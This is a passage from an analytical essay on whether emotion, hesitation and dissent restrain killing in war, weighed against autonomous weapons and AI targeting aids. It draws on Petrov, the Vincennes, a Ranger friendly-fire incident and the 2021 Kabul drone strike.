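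Sources disagree about even the basic facts of Eatherly's life. The foreword to *Burning Conscience* says he spent thirteen months on patrols over the South Pacific and had a breakdown in 1943, whereas *Time* says he served in the United States until the Air Force picked his unit for the atomic raids. *Commentary* says he flew into a mushroom cloud at the Bikini tests of 1946, but *Time* says he failed to win a place in them. Nobody can now establish what he felt. Dugger's mixed verdict seems the most plausible, since a man can feel guilty and also enjoy being famous for his guilt.

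Even if Eatherly's guilt was entirely real, it came too late to protect anyone in Hiroshima. Harrington writes that 90 servicemen flew the atomic bombing missions and that only Eatherly publicly declared remorse. Paul Tibbets, who piloted the *Enola Gay*, said in 1989 that the morality of dropping the bomb "was not my business". These crews were capable of human feeling and still completed both missions. The case therefore illustrates Anders's fear that people can become parts of a machine, which is the only point Renic and Schwarz need from it. It is poor evidence that feeling restrains people.

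### How systematic killing weakens restraint

Arkin and Heller blame much wrongdoing in war on anger, fear and stress. Renic and Schwarz agree, but reply that this leaves out calm killing, which has included some of the worst in history. They object to "intensified systematization", in which calculating, classifying and optimising for elimination come before everything else. They do not object to systems as such, since the law of war is itself a system of fixed rules.

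They give four main historical cases. In the Second Boer War, British columns under Herbert Kitchener swept the country in drives organised like a sporting shoot, counted a weekly "bag" of killed, wounded and captured, and cleared women and children off the land. In the Nazi camps, prisoners wore coloured triangles that marked them as political prisoners, criminals, homosexuals, Jews and so on. In Vietnam, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense and a former Ford executive, measured progress by the number of enemy dead. American soldiers came to see anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothing as a potential enemy, and a medic recalled the body count as "a real incentivizing of death".

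The last case is the American drone programme. Officials first justified it as a way to kill confirmed terrorists at the highest level, but standards fell as the strikes became routine. Barack Obama later said that the machinery had become too easy to use. An intelligence source said that analysts knew a man as a "selector", a piece of identifying data, and stopped using his name long before anyone asked whether killing him was legitimate. Renic and Schwarz say that autonomous weapons are not morally equivalent to genocide. They use the extreme cases because the process is easier to see there.

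They explain the process using the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 asked what weakens people's usual inhibitions against violence. He thought hatred played a substantial part in mass killing but was not the main cause, and he named three other processes. Authorization occurs when a legitimate authority orders, encourages or tolerates violence, so that people no longer regard it as their own choice. Routinization turns the violence into a job with procedures, which leaves people fewer decisions to make and keeps their minds on doing each step well. Dehumanization leads people to see the victims as outside the protection of moral rules. Kelman thought it also damages the perpetrators, who lose the habit of acting on their own values.

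Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons strengthen all three. People give the computer some of the authority of a superior officer, because they rarely understand how it reaches its results and believe it to be more rational than they are. Designers, programmers, commanders and operators each do part of the work, and the software resolves the ambiguous cases in which someone might have stopped to think. An image classifier processes a picture as an array of numbers and returns a category with a percentage, so a person becomes a target by resembling other entries in the data. They also quote the legal scholar Christof Heyns, who observed that the victim of such a weapon cannot make even a futile appeal to the attacker's humanity.

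Kelman's account fits decision-support systems better than fully autonomous weapons. He was explaining how people come to do things they would normally refuse to do, and this may happen to an officer who approves one recommended name after another. When a weapon selects its own target, no person is making that choice, so there are no inhibitions to weaken. That may well be worse, but it is a different problem. The three processes still apply to the commander who sends the weapon out.

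In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, Güneysu also applies Kelman's scheme, and even calls killing by these weapons no different from the mass murders of the Nazi bureaucracy. He imagines a weapon working through a daily kill quota. A commander could set such a quota, but autonomy does not require one, and McNamara's subordinates pursued high body counts without autonomous weapons.

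### Whether dispassion causes atrocities

The four cases show that people can kill calmly on a huge scale, but not that calm caused the killing, because Renic and Schwarz selected episodes that were both systematic and terrible. A proper test would also include systematic uses of force that stayed within the law, and massacres by people in a rage. Calm and emotional violence also occur together. In Vietnam, officials in Washington wanted high body counts, and some of the men who did the killing were frightened and angry.

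The best evidence for a causal link comes from the Nazi case. Many of the men who shot Jews at close range in 1941 found it hard to bear, and their superiors turned to gas partly for that reason. Renic and Schwarz mention that the new methods avoided the "horrors of face-to-face-killing". However, the shooters had already killed hundreds of thousands of people, so their distress made the killing harder to keep up but did not stop it. The leaders who ordered it were also not dispassionate, since they hated Jews.

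The drone programme raises a different difficulty. In a footnote, Renic and Schwarz grant that dehumanization in the programme occurred mainly at the level of policy, and that numerous accounts of drone use describe intimacy and psychological strain. So some of the people most troubled by the strikes had little say over the standards for choosing targets, and those standards slipped anyway. Obama says he responded with a substantial set of internal reforms, which relied on procedure rather than on anyone feeling worse about the killing.

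Dispassion therefore seems to help atrocities continue more than it causes them. The main causes in these cases were orders, quotas and crude categories, and calm made it easier for people to keep following them. An army that took this seriously would worry first about who sets the categories and whether anyone gets credit for numbers, and much less about keeping its analysts upset.

### Pity as a way of noticing

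A more positive argument for emotion is also that people need it to see what is at stake. In *AI, war and (in)humanity*, a post on an International Committee of the Red Cross blog, Wilson (2025) writes that emotions prompt empathy and caution, which help people judge complicated situations. She takes up a claim by the political scientist Valerie Morkevicius that the messiness of war is good and that armies ought to maintain it for the sake of ethical decisions. Morkevicius writes that our awareness of how fragile life is makes us, "at least on our better days", treat killing as a serious matter for the killer as well as the victim.

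Suppose a drone crew is watching a man whom an analyst has marked as a courier, and he stops to lift a small girl over a ditch. The targeting criteria don't cover this, but a crew member who feels a pang at the sight may start to wonder whether the girl lives in the house he is heading for, and who else lives there. The answer bears on proportionality, and the crew can check it. If this happens often, pity improves people's discernment as well as making them reluctant to kill.

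Fear also directs attention, and on a tense street it can make a soldier mistake a phone for a pistol. Wilson accepts that emotions lead to revenge killings and that people are capable of calculated cruelty, but she replies that AI is no more predictable than people, because its workings are opaque. This reply is weak, because an army can measure how often a system makes mistakes without understanding why, much as a doctor can know a drug's failure rate without knowing how it works.

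A better defence would distinguish the emotions people feel in combat from those they feel at a distance. A reviewer a thousand miles from the fighting has no reason to fear for his or her own life, but can still feel pity. Arkin's evidence about anger and heavy combat therefore doesn't count for much against keeping a person in that role. But pity is biased towards the people the reviewer can see. If the courier is carrying a detonator, the reviewer sees the courier on the screen but not the people the detonator will kill next week.

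### Moral judgment as a skill that needs practice

Someone may have the right feelings and still judge badly for lack of practice. The philosopher Shannon Vallor developed the idea of moral deskilling by analogy with factory workers who lost their craft when machines took over their work. She also accepted that technology might sometimes improve moral skills.

Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, apply a similar argument to decision-support systems. Both teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, and they want the Army to use AI. They start from Aristotle's *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to work out what one ought to do in a particular situation. Rules cannot replace it, because nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. People acquire it by exercising it, as they become brave by doing brave things. But repeatedly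 deferring to a machine also forms a habit. An officer who keeps accepting recommendations without thinking learns not to deliberate, and on their argument this harm occurs even if every recommendation is correct.

Renic and Schwarz similarly say that a system built for speed leaves little room for judgment and self-reflection. Güneysu expects officers to gradually lose most of the substance of military virtue while keeping its outward forms.

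All this is plausible but mostly theoretical. Ringquist and Thompson describe the Israeli army's use of AI in Gaza and expressly leave aside whether any officer lost moral skill as a result. Güneysu draws lessons from American "signature strikes", in which drones attacked unidentified men whose behaviour matched a pattern. Human pilots flew those drones, and usually several people watched the video. If the strikes went as badly as he says, they show that people can apply a crude pattern without an autonomous weapon, but not that anyone's judgment had decayed.

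The closest measurements come from other occupations. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away some automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls fairly well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

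Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied doctors in four Polish clinics that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations without the software, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so something else may explain part of the drop.

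Telling a rifle from a rake depends partly on trained perception, and that skill can probably fade in the same way. It is much less clear whether people also get worse at weighing a family's lives against the destruction of a rocket launcher. Practice improves judgment mainly when people find out whether they were right. An officer who approves a strike may never learn who was in the house, so officers may never have developed some of the moral skill that AI is supposed to erode.

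The harm of deskilling also has to be weighed against the software's accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that practised officers classify 90% of targets correctly, the software classifies 95% correctly, and officers who have come to depend on it manage only 80% when it fails. An army that adopts the software will then do better overall unless it has to work without it in more than a third of cases. This calculation overstates the software's advantage, because officers who have lost their skill will also be worse at catching its mistakes. Still, the software's benefits can outweigh the harm of deskilling. An Aristotelian would object that the officers' character matters in itself and does not belong in such a calculation, which is a version of the intrinsic claim.

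Ringquist and Thompson recommend teaching officers to do staff work both with and without AI, and training them against overreliance. This seems sensible, and it weakens the case for preserving difficulty in real attacks. If officers can practise in exercises, armies don't need to make real killing slower to educate them. The case would be stronger if exercises proved too comfortable to teach what a real decision teaches, but an army could test this.

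### Where Renic and Schwarz disagree with Heller

In their 2025 reply to Heller, Schwarz and Renic agree with him that soldiers are morally and cognitively flawed, and that putting a human supervisor over an autonomous weapon does not solve its moral problems. They deny that critics of these weapons think people in war are good. Their remaining disagreement with Heller is partly about facts and partly about values, and the two are easy to confuse.

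The factual dispute is about how accurately machines recognise objects. Heller cited one company's claim that its software recognised objects with 94.78% accuracy, and another's claim of nearly 95% certainty in detecting weapons. Schwarz and Renic point out that the second figure comes from a promotional video for a product meant for shopping malls and hotels. They add that such systems can make mistakes when a real battlefield differs even slightly from their training data.

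Even if the figure were accurate in war, most of the people a detector flagged could still be unarmed. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time about both armed and unarmed people, and 20 people in a crowd of 1,000 have guns. It will flag 19 of the 20, along with 49 unarmed people, so over 70% of those it flags will be unarmed.

Schwarz and Renic's argument is well supported here, but it could soon become outdated. Engineers tend to reduce some of the problems it lists, such as poor image quality and too little data on violent behaviour, and Schwarz and Renic admit that some may go away. They call the belief that autonomous weapons will one day outperform people an article of faith, but their own expectation that these weapons will make war more brutal is also a forecast. Part of their evidence comes from Maven, with which a person could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour. That rate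 is alarming, but it comes from people hurrying to keep up with software, and Heller could cite this as support for his view of people.

He could also cite a footnote in *Crimes of Dispassion*, where Renic and Schwarz report the analyst Larry Lewis's finding that human misidentification caused close to half of the civilian casualties inflicted by American forces in Afghanistan. Better sensors could therefore save many civilians.

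No test could settle the disagreement about values. Heller complains that his opponents' principles would forbid autonomous weapons even if the weapons killed fewer civilians, and Schwarz and Renic do not really deny this. They hold that machines and people should not be judged by the same standard of effectiveness, because a machine has no conception of the value of a life or the horror of a violent death. Heller compares these weapons to "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at a place without knowing who is there. Schwarz and Renic reply that such a soldier still understands what it means to kill somebody.

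This is a form of the intrinsic claim, so neither Heller's statistics nor the shortcomings of machine vision can settle it. But it needs more support than Schwarz and Renic give it. The soldier in Heller's example understands what he is doing, but so does the person who activates an autonomous weapon. The difference seems to be how much that person knows about who will die, which depends on the weapon and its orders. Someone who releases a weapon for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea, to attack only warships, knows a good deal, while someone who releases it over a city for a week knows very little. The argument about understanding is therefore a better case for strict limits on where and for how long such weapons operate than for the view that all of them are evil.

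### The people who carry the weight

Anyone who wants to keep emotional weight in war must acknowledge that it injures the people who carry it. Renic and Schwarz quote Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues, who argue, much as Riesen does, that autonomous weapons could spare soldiers this harm. Cappuccio's group think this holds even if the machines cannot solve complex ethical puzzles, which should worry anyone the machines might attack.

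Drone crews are the obvious people to study because they kill without being in danger themselves. *An Analysis of Post-Traumatic Stress Symptoms in United States Air Force Drone Operators* (Chappelle et al., 2014) surveyed 1,084 of them and found that 4.3%, or about 47, reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. The paper compares this with rates of 10% to 18% among troops returning from deployment.

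*Mental Health Diagnoses and Counseling Among Pilots of Remotely Piloted Aircraft in the United States Air Force* (Otto and Webber, 2013) used medical records instead. Among 709 drone pilots, 8.2% had received a mental health diagnosis or counselling, compared with 6.0% of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and earlier mental health problems.

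These figures don't support the popular belief that drone crews are uniquely damaged. They may be too low, since pilots who admit to psychological trouble can lose their permission to fly. More importantly, neither study measured moral injury. Doctors designed the diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder largely around danger and horror, so a sensor operator who sleeps soundly but believes he has done something unforgivable might not meet the criteria.

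Whether armies may let people suffer in this way depends on what the suffering achieves. Armies already ask soldiers to accept physical danger for the sake of civilians, for example by moving closer to confirm a target. If it is right to ask soldiers to risk injury, it is hard to see why asking them to risk distress would always be wrong, provided it makes civilians safer. But a crew member's distress cannot restrain a president or a general who never hears of it. It may not make the crew member gentler either, since troops with mental health problems reported more mistreatment of civilians in the Army's Iraq survey.

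The timing of the feeling also matters, because doubt before a strike can change what happens, whereas guilt afterwards can at most affect the next strike. An army could therefore leave room for doubt beforehand and do everything possible to help its people afterwards. Doubt and guilt are probably connected, since some people hesitate because they expect to feel guilty later. But few people would deny a surgeon treatment for grief over a dead patient just because the grief might make the surgeon more careful, and a drone pilot deserves the same consideration.

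Autonomous weapons might not end this suffering, because people can suffer moral injury for what a machine did, even when they are not at fault. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver will feel something that no bystander feels, and we would think less of him if he shrugged it off. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. An officer who activates a weapon that then kills a child is in much the same position, and it is close to what Anders meant by "guiltlessly guilty". The officer may even suffer more than a soldier who shot the wrong person, because the soldier can at least say what he thought he saw, while the officer may never find out why the weapon fired. If a commander had promised that the weapon was safe, the officer may also feel betrayed.

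Riesen's argument that autonomous weapons spread blame thinly assumes that people divide the blame among themselves. If Anders was right about him, Eatherly felt guilty for the whole bombing of Hiroshima, though he had only reported the weather. But he was the only one of 90 airmen to express such guilt in public. If an army relied on guilt to restrain the people who launch autonomous weapons, that guilt could ruin a few of them and might hardly affect the rest.

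## Human decisions under pressure from Petrov to Kabul

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had his doubts early enough to affect the outcome, unlike Claude Eatherly, whose remorse came too late. On the night of 26 September 1983, Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, a satellite system that watched for American missile launches. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier and feared retaliation. Shortly after midnight, a siren sounded and a panel flashed "Start". Oko had reported one American missile, and then it reported four more.

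### Petrov's doubt, his reasons and his luck

Accounts differ on how long Petrov had. DePastino, writing for the Veterans Breakfast Club, says the first warhead was due in 12 minutes, but according to an account in the National Security Archive, Petrov relaxed only after about 23 minutes, when the missiles would have hit. He and his colleagues spent the first 15 seconds in shock, according to Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013). Another officer shouted at him to stay calm and do his job. Petrov correctly decided that the alarm was false. RFE/RL reports that Oko had registered sunlight on cloud tops as missile launches, and that the program meant to filter out such reflections had failed.

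Petrov had reasons to doubt the alarm, although he often spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut" and people usually tell his story as a triumph of intuition. He thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and Soviet officials had rushed Oko into service. These reasons were good enough to persuade someone with no gut feeling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. An alarm would then be real only about 1% of the time. If 1 in 50 real attacks and half of all false alarms involved so few missiles, the chance of a real attack would fall to about 1 in 2,500. Even if the tension of that month made an attack 100 times more likely, the chance would be only about 4%.

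His doubt probably helped by making him stop and consider these reasons when a panel indicated the matter was settled. He told RFE/RL that he hadn't wanted to make a mistake.

Petrov was also lucky, because his best reason for doubting the alarm was the small number of launches it showed, and a different fault could have shown hundreds. In November 1979, someone at the American warning centre in Colorado mistakenly ran a training tape that showed a full-scale Soviet attack. The officers there could not dismiss the attack as too small to be real, but they ruled it out by checking the satellites and radars directly. Petrov later suggested that it mattered who was on duty, since he had a civilian education and his colleagues were career soldiers who had learned to follow orders.

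It is less clear that Petrov saved the world. In DePastino's account, he did nothing instead of calling headquarters. But the Daily Kos article says that the apparent launch of five missiles had already triggered an automatic alert to the general staff, so Petrov's contribution was to tell his superiors that the alert was false. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that retaliation required confirmation from several sources, according to an article on RallyPoint, a social network for the American military. Russia had an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody knows what Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, would have done if told that missiles were coming.

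Connecting Oko directly to the Soviet missiles would have removed the person whose doubt mattered. But a different kind of automation might have spared Petrov the decision. Software could have compared the satellite warning with ground radar and shown him that the radar had detected nothing. He would still have had to wait some minutes, because radar can detect a missile only once it rises above the horizon.

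Petrov's superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him over his paperwork and reassigned him. He retired early and later had a nervous breakdown.

### The Vincennes and the data its crew misread

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The flight left 27 minutes late, at 10:17, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*. The cruiser's crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. Captain Will Rogers fired less than four minutes after learning of a possible threat. Two missiles destroyed the plane nine miles from the ship and killed all 290 people on board, including 66 children.

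Iran Air Flight 655 was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor, but the crew of the Vincennes believed it was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis, the ship's network of radars and computers, had measured the flight correctly and that the crew had misinterpreted its data. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, Fogarty concluded that stress from the gunboat battle, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet* reports that the crew had never been in combat before.

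The distortion seems to have come from expectation. Once somebody had identified the plane as an F-14, the crew expected to see an attack, and people called out a falling altitude while the number on their consoles was rising. They had reason to be afraid, because a year earlier the frigate USS *Stark* had not fired on an approaching Iraqi jet, and the jet's missiles killed 37 of the frigate's sailors.

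Arkin cites the *Vincennes* as an example of distortion under stress, and the case supports him better than most. But even for a machine without fear, the same wrong identification would have been a reason to shoot early, because the ship had hundreds of people on board. So Arkin's point that a robot can risk waiting does not apply there.

Fogarty's emphasis on stress also suited the Navy. Time reported that Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the inquiry would discredit Aegis. The system measured the plane's altitude correctly but didn't show it on the large screens. Operators read it as a number on a smaller display and had to remember earlier readings to know whether the plane was climbing. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered psychological testing for Aegis operators, but also changes to the displays.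 He would have had little reason to change the displays unless their design had contributed to the error.

An arrow or the word "climbing" beside the track might have corrected the mistake. Letting Aegis decide whether to fire would have been riskier, since it would probably have relied on the crew's label for the plane. Without the computer, the crew would have had even less information.

Some people did disagree. One officer on the *Vincennes* called out that the plane might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. Officers on the *Sides*, a nearby frigate, tracked the same aircraft and judged it no threat. Nobody had much chance to settle the question in four minutes.

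The first official statements put the plane outside the corridor, at 7,800 feet and descending. A month later, according to Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, American officials acknowledged that it had been inside the corridor, at 12,000 feet, and had not been descending. Carlucci disciplined nobody, and he had Central Command withdraw the one administrative censure it had issued. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $62 million to the victims' families.

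### Ray Ramos and the wrong location in Khost

The crew of the *Vincennes* had information that contradicted their judgment, but in August 2009 Ray Ramos thought he had none. According to his account in *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), his US Army Ranger platoon was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan. His men had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet and taken several casualties. He could hear unease in his squad leaders' voices. Radio intercepts suggested that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers saw movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it.

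Ramos authorised his men to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. They wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight to a ricochet. Ramos remembers a panicked radio call and his stomach dropping. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

He now argues that removing people from such decisions would be a mistake. He accepts that AI might have helped him by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in orderly airspace. But he thinks decisions on the ground are difficult in a different way. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and social cues to judge which. He writes that AI only computes and does not make such judgments.

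This is an odd lesson to draw from a failure of human judgment, and the shooting does not establish it. Ramos had experienced troops, air support and consistent reports, and he still got it wrong. He could reply that a machine would have done worse, but the incident gives no evidence either way, since no machine was making the same decision. The flight from Bandar Abbas is some evidence against his view. It was in the kind of orderly airspace where he thinks machines do well, and the computer had the right altitude while people convinced themselves of the wrong one.

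His experience does support two narrower points. An officer who says at once "that was my decision" gives the wounded men and the commander somebody to question, which a weapon cannot do. His reports may also have looked stronger together than they were. If the intercepts had led the snipers and machine-gunners to expect fighters on that ridge, the later reports partly repeated the first one. The American officers who checked the location of the supposed Yugoslav office in 1999 made much the same mistake with written records.

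Ramos had probably mistaken the other Rangers' movement for the enemy's, so a display of their positions might have helped him more than any software for judging intent. The display would have left the decision with him.

### Eight hours of watching in Kabul

Unlike Ramos, who had to decide in a firefight, the American team that killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021 was not under fire and watched its target for eight hours. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at the airport, where American forces were evacuating people before leaving the country. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led the regional command, said in a press briefing that his people had received more than 60 reports of imminent threats in 36 hours, some of which conflicted (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla.

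At 8:52 in the morning, a white Corolla stopped at a compound that analysts associated with ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. Drones followed the car around Kabul. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. He collected his employer's laptop, drove colleagues to and from work and filled containers with water to take home. Khan (2023), in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*, obtained part of the military's file on how analysts interpreted his movements. They judged a package to be explosives because of the "careful handling and size", and thought his "erratic route" was an attempt to avoid cameras. An official took the closing of the gate behind the car at Ahmadi's house as a sign of a plot. At 4:53 in the afternoon, a Hellfire missile killed Ahmadi, two other men and seven children.

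Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had been directly involved. According to the Department of the Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), he concluded that errors of execution combined with poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading evidence as support for what one already believes. Said found that the people involved sincerely thought they were stopping an attack, and he found no violation of the law of war. He told reporters that a team could have interpreted the same intelligence as harmless, Stars and Stripes (2021) reported. For example, the strike team noticed when Ahmadi received a computer bag because, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the airport bomber had used such a bag.

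Eight hours of surveillance could have made the analysts surer of their mistake. A driver's action is evidence of a plot only if a bomber is more likely to take it than an ordinary driver, and ordinary drivers in Kabul also carry bags and make detours. As an invented example, suppose the analysts began with a 10% suspicion and saw six things that a bomber and an aid worker were equally likely to do. Their suspicion should have stayed at 10%. If they treated each sighting as twice as likely to come from a bomber, it would have risen to about 88%, and watching longer would have raised it further unless they asked whether an ordinary driver was just as likely to do the same things.

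The officers themselves disagree about whether the team was short of time. McKenzie called it "not a rushed strike" but said in the same briefing that his people had been under "extreme time pressure". In Said's view, the schedule made careful analysis difficult. Khan reports that, before the strike, new intelligence indicated that the airport attack had been put off until the next day, but the team feared losing the car. The team could have waited but did not, which is hard to reconcile with either account.

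Disagreement that might have saved the family did not reach the team in time. Support crews elsewhere could offer context only through a secure chat. Said's investigators later found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before launch, though Said insisted that the child was "100% not obvious". Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* asks why nobody on the team was assigned to look for children. Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand's *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10* reports that the CIA warned only after the launch that civilians were probably present, possibly including children in the car. The team also did not know that one of Ahmadi's stops was his aid group's office.

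Software that searched every frame for people might have found the child, and a map of aid offices might have changed how the analysts read the morning's journey. But software that searched for white Corollas near the compound would have flagged Ahmadi too, since the Corolla is the most common car in Afghanistan. The best remedy in this case was probably the red-teaming that Said proposed, in which some people are assigned to argue against the team's working assumption. A display could support them by showing an innocent explanation beside each suspicious one.

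The threat was real. Rockets hit the airport the next day, and reporters identified the car that had launched them as a white Toyota. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous", although analysts had concluded within three hours that it had killed at least three children. The Pentagon punished nobody. In 2022 it announced training on cognitive bias and teams to assess civilian harm. Pete Hegseth, the current defense secretary, has since overseen the dismantling of such efforts, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*.

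### How messiness worked in the four decisions

| Case | Uncertainty | Delay | Emotional weight | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov | A false warning from a new system | Roughly 12 to 23 minutes | Shock and doubt | Petrov rejected the computer's warning |
| *Vincennes* | Correct data that the crew misread | Under 4 minutes | Fear for the ship | An officer's brief warning |
| Khost | Reports that agreed and were wrong | A decision in mid-firefight | Unease after 20 hours of combat | None in the reports Ramos received |
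| Kabul | Ordinary acts that looked suspicious | 8 hours | Alarm after the airport bombing | A warning that came too late |

Having more time did not go with deciding better. The Kabul team had at least 20 times as long as Petrov and used it to collect support for a conclusion it had already reached. Petrov used his few minutes to ask whether the warning made sense. (Delay was certainly too short on the *Vincennes*, where even a good objection had no time to grow into an argument.)

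Emotion helped or harmed depending on which mistake people feared. Petrov feared starting a war by passing on a false alarm. Rogers and the Kabul team feared letting an attacker through, and that fear made weak evidence seem like enough. Keeping fear in the decision may therefore lead to more killing, especially when an army's own people are in danger. This fits Heller's view of soldiers, but it doesn't mean decision-makers should feel nothing. Someone in Qatar who was as worried about the driver's family as about the airport might have asked to wait until the next day.

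Uncertainty is harder to classify as good or bad, because the people who ordered the three mistaken shootings felt too little of it. Better sensors would have reduced the real uncertainty in Khost and Kabul, but the sensors on the *Vincennes* were fine, and the crew needed something to make it less confident.

These cases support preserving disagreement more than any other part of war's messiness. In Kabul and on the *Vincennes*, someone understood what was happening better than the people who fired but could not change the decision. Yet an objector can also be wrong. If the missiles Oko reported had been real, an officer who argued against the warning would have wasted some of the few minutes his leaders had to respond.

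### Soldiers who would not shoot

Petrov held back because he thought the attack was not real, but some soldiers have held fire against people they knew were the enemy. The philosopher Michael Walzer collected several such stories in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Robert Graves, a British officer in the First World War, was looking through his telescopic sight when he saw a German taking a bath, and he disliked the idea of shooting a naked man. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, saw a half-dressed man run along the top of a trench while holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell wrote that he had come to shoot fascists, but this man was "visibly a fellow-creature". Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer, had an Austrian in his sights and could not fire once the man lit a cigarette.

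The law did not require this restraint. Enemy soldiers remain lawful targets while they wash, dress or smoke, unless they surrender or are too badly hurt to fight. Walzer accepts that rule but thinks the refusals reveal something basic about it, because a soldier who sees an enemy doing ordinary things recognises a person who could have a right to life like anyone else's. In signal detection terms, this restraint reflects reluctance rather than discernment, since none of the three men doubted who the target was.

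A machine would also be least likely to show this sort of restraint. Engineers could write a rule against shooting people in the bath, but no list of rules would have covered a man holding up his trousers. A weapon that selects targets by uniform or behaviour might treat a bathing soldier simply as an easy target.

The full stories are less comforting. Graves handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the bather. Orwell admitted that he was a poor shot and was thinking mainly about getting back to his own trench, so the trousers were only part of his reason for not firing. Any enemy who survived might have killed someone later. So a defender of the instrumental claim can't easily count these refusals as better decisions. They serve better as evidence that many people share the intuition behind the intrinsic claim, that a person should find it hard to kill another.

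Watching someone closely does not always produce the sympathy Orwell felt when he saw an enemy soldier holding up his trousers. The drone crews over Kabul watched Ahmadi carry water and give his colleagues lifts, which are just as ordinary. But they had started with the mistaken belief that he was a bomber, and they interpreted each act as part of a plot.

### Why the famous refusals are a biased sample

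*The Man Who Saved the World*, an article about Petrov, is part of a series called "Heroes and Hiccups" by NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks. Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, opens with the same night. Petrov's story draws this attention because he was right and the stakes were so high. An officer who dismissed a true warning would not be celebrated as a hero, and if a false alarm had started a nuclear war, few people would have been left to write about it. Russia Matters reports that General George Butler, who took over the American nuclear bomber and missile command in 1991, attributed the world's escape to "skill, luck and divine intervention" and suspected that divine intervention had contributed most.

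This bias can make holding fire look much wiser than it is. Suppose soldiers refuse to shoot on 100 occasions, and half of the refusals save innocent people while the other half let an attacker go on to kill. If the public hears about 25 of the first kind and 2 of the second, 93% of the refusals it knows about were right.

Refusals to fire that lead to deaths are rarely recorded because people usually can't trace a later death to a shot that wasn't fired. The *Stark* is an exception because the missiles struck the ship that had held its fire. Even a public accusation can be hard to judge. Tyler Vargas-Andrews, a marine sniper badly wounded in the Kabul airport bombing, told Congress in 2023 that his team had seen a man who matched the bomber's description but had not received permission to shoot. A military review concluded the next year that the man was not the bomber. Shooting him might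 have killed an innocent man without preventing the attack.

Disasters are also more likely to be investigated than ordinary decisions, so the *Vincennes* and Kabul cases show how human judgment fails but not how often. McKenzie complained that the attacks his forces had prevented went unnoticed, because it is "very difficult to prove the negative". He is right, but he had also counted the strike on Ahmadi as a prevented attack until reporters investigated it. Just Security doubts that the truth would have come out if the missile had landed in a remote part of Somalia or Yemen, where there are fewer journalists and security cameras. Mistaken strikes are therefore missing from the record too, probably in large numbers.

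Armies could correct some of this by recording the strikes that officers refuse and whatever they later learn about the people spared. They would need to follow up approved strikes just as carefully, including those that nobody complains about. These records would be better evidence about the value of human hesitation than another account of Petrov's decision.

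## RAND's war games and Roger Fisher's launch proposal

Armies could learn much about ordinary strikes from better records, but not about nuclear ones, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. To learn how leaders might behave on the brink of nuclear war, researchers have turned to games and surveys. Some of the earliest games took place in the mid-1950s at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute funded by the US Air Force. Two of RAND's divisions each built a "Cold War Game". Players were quick to use hydrogen bombs in one game and never used them in the other. Emery (2021) studied RAND's archives in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* and concluded that emotion explained the difference.

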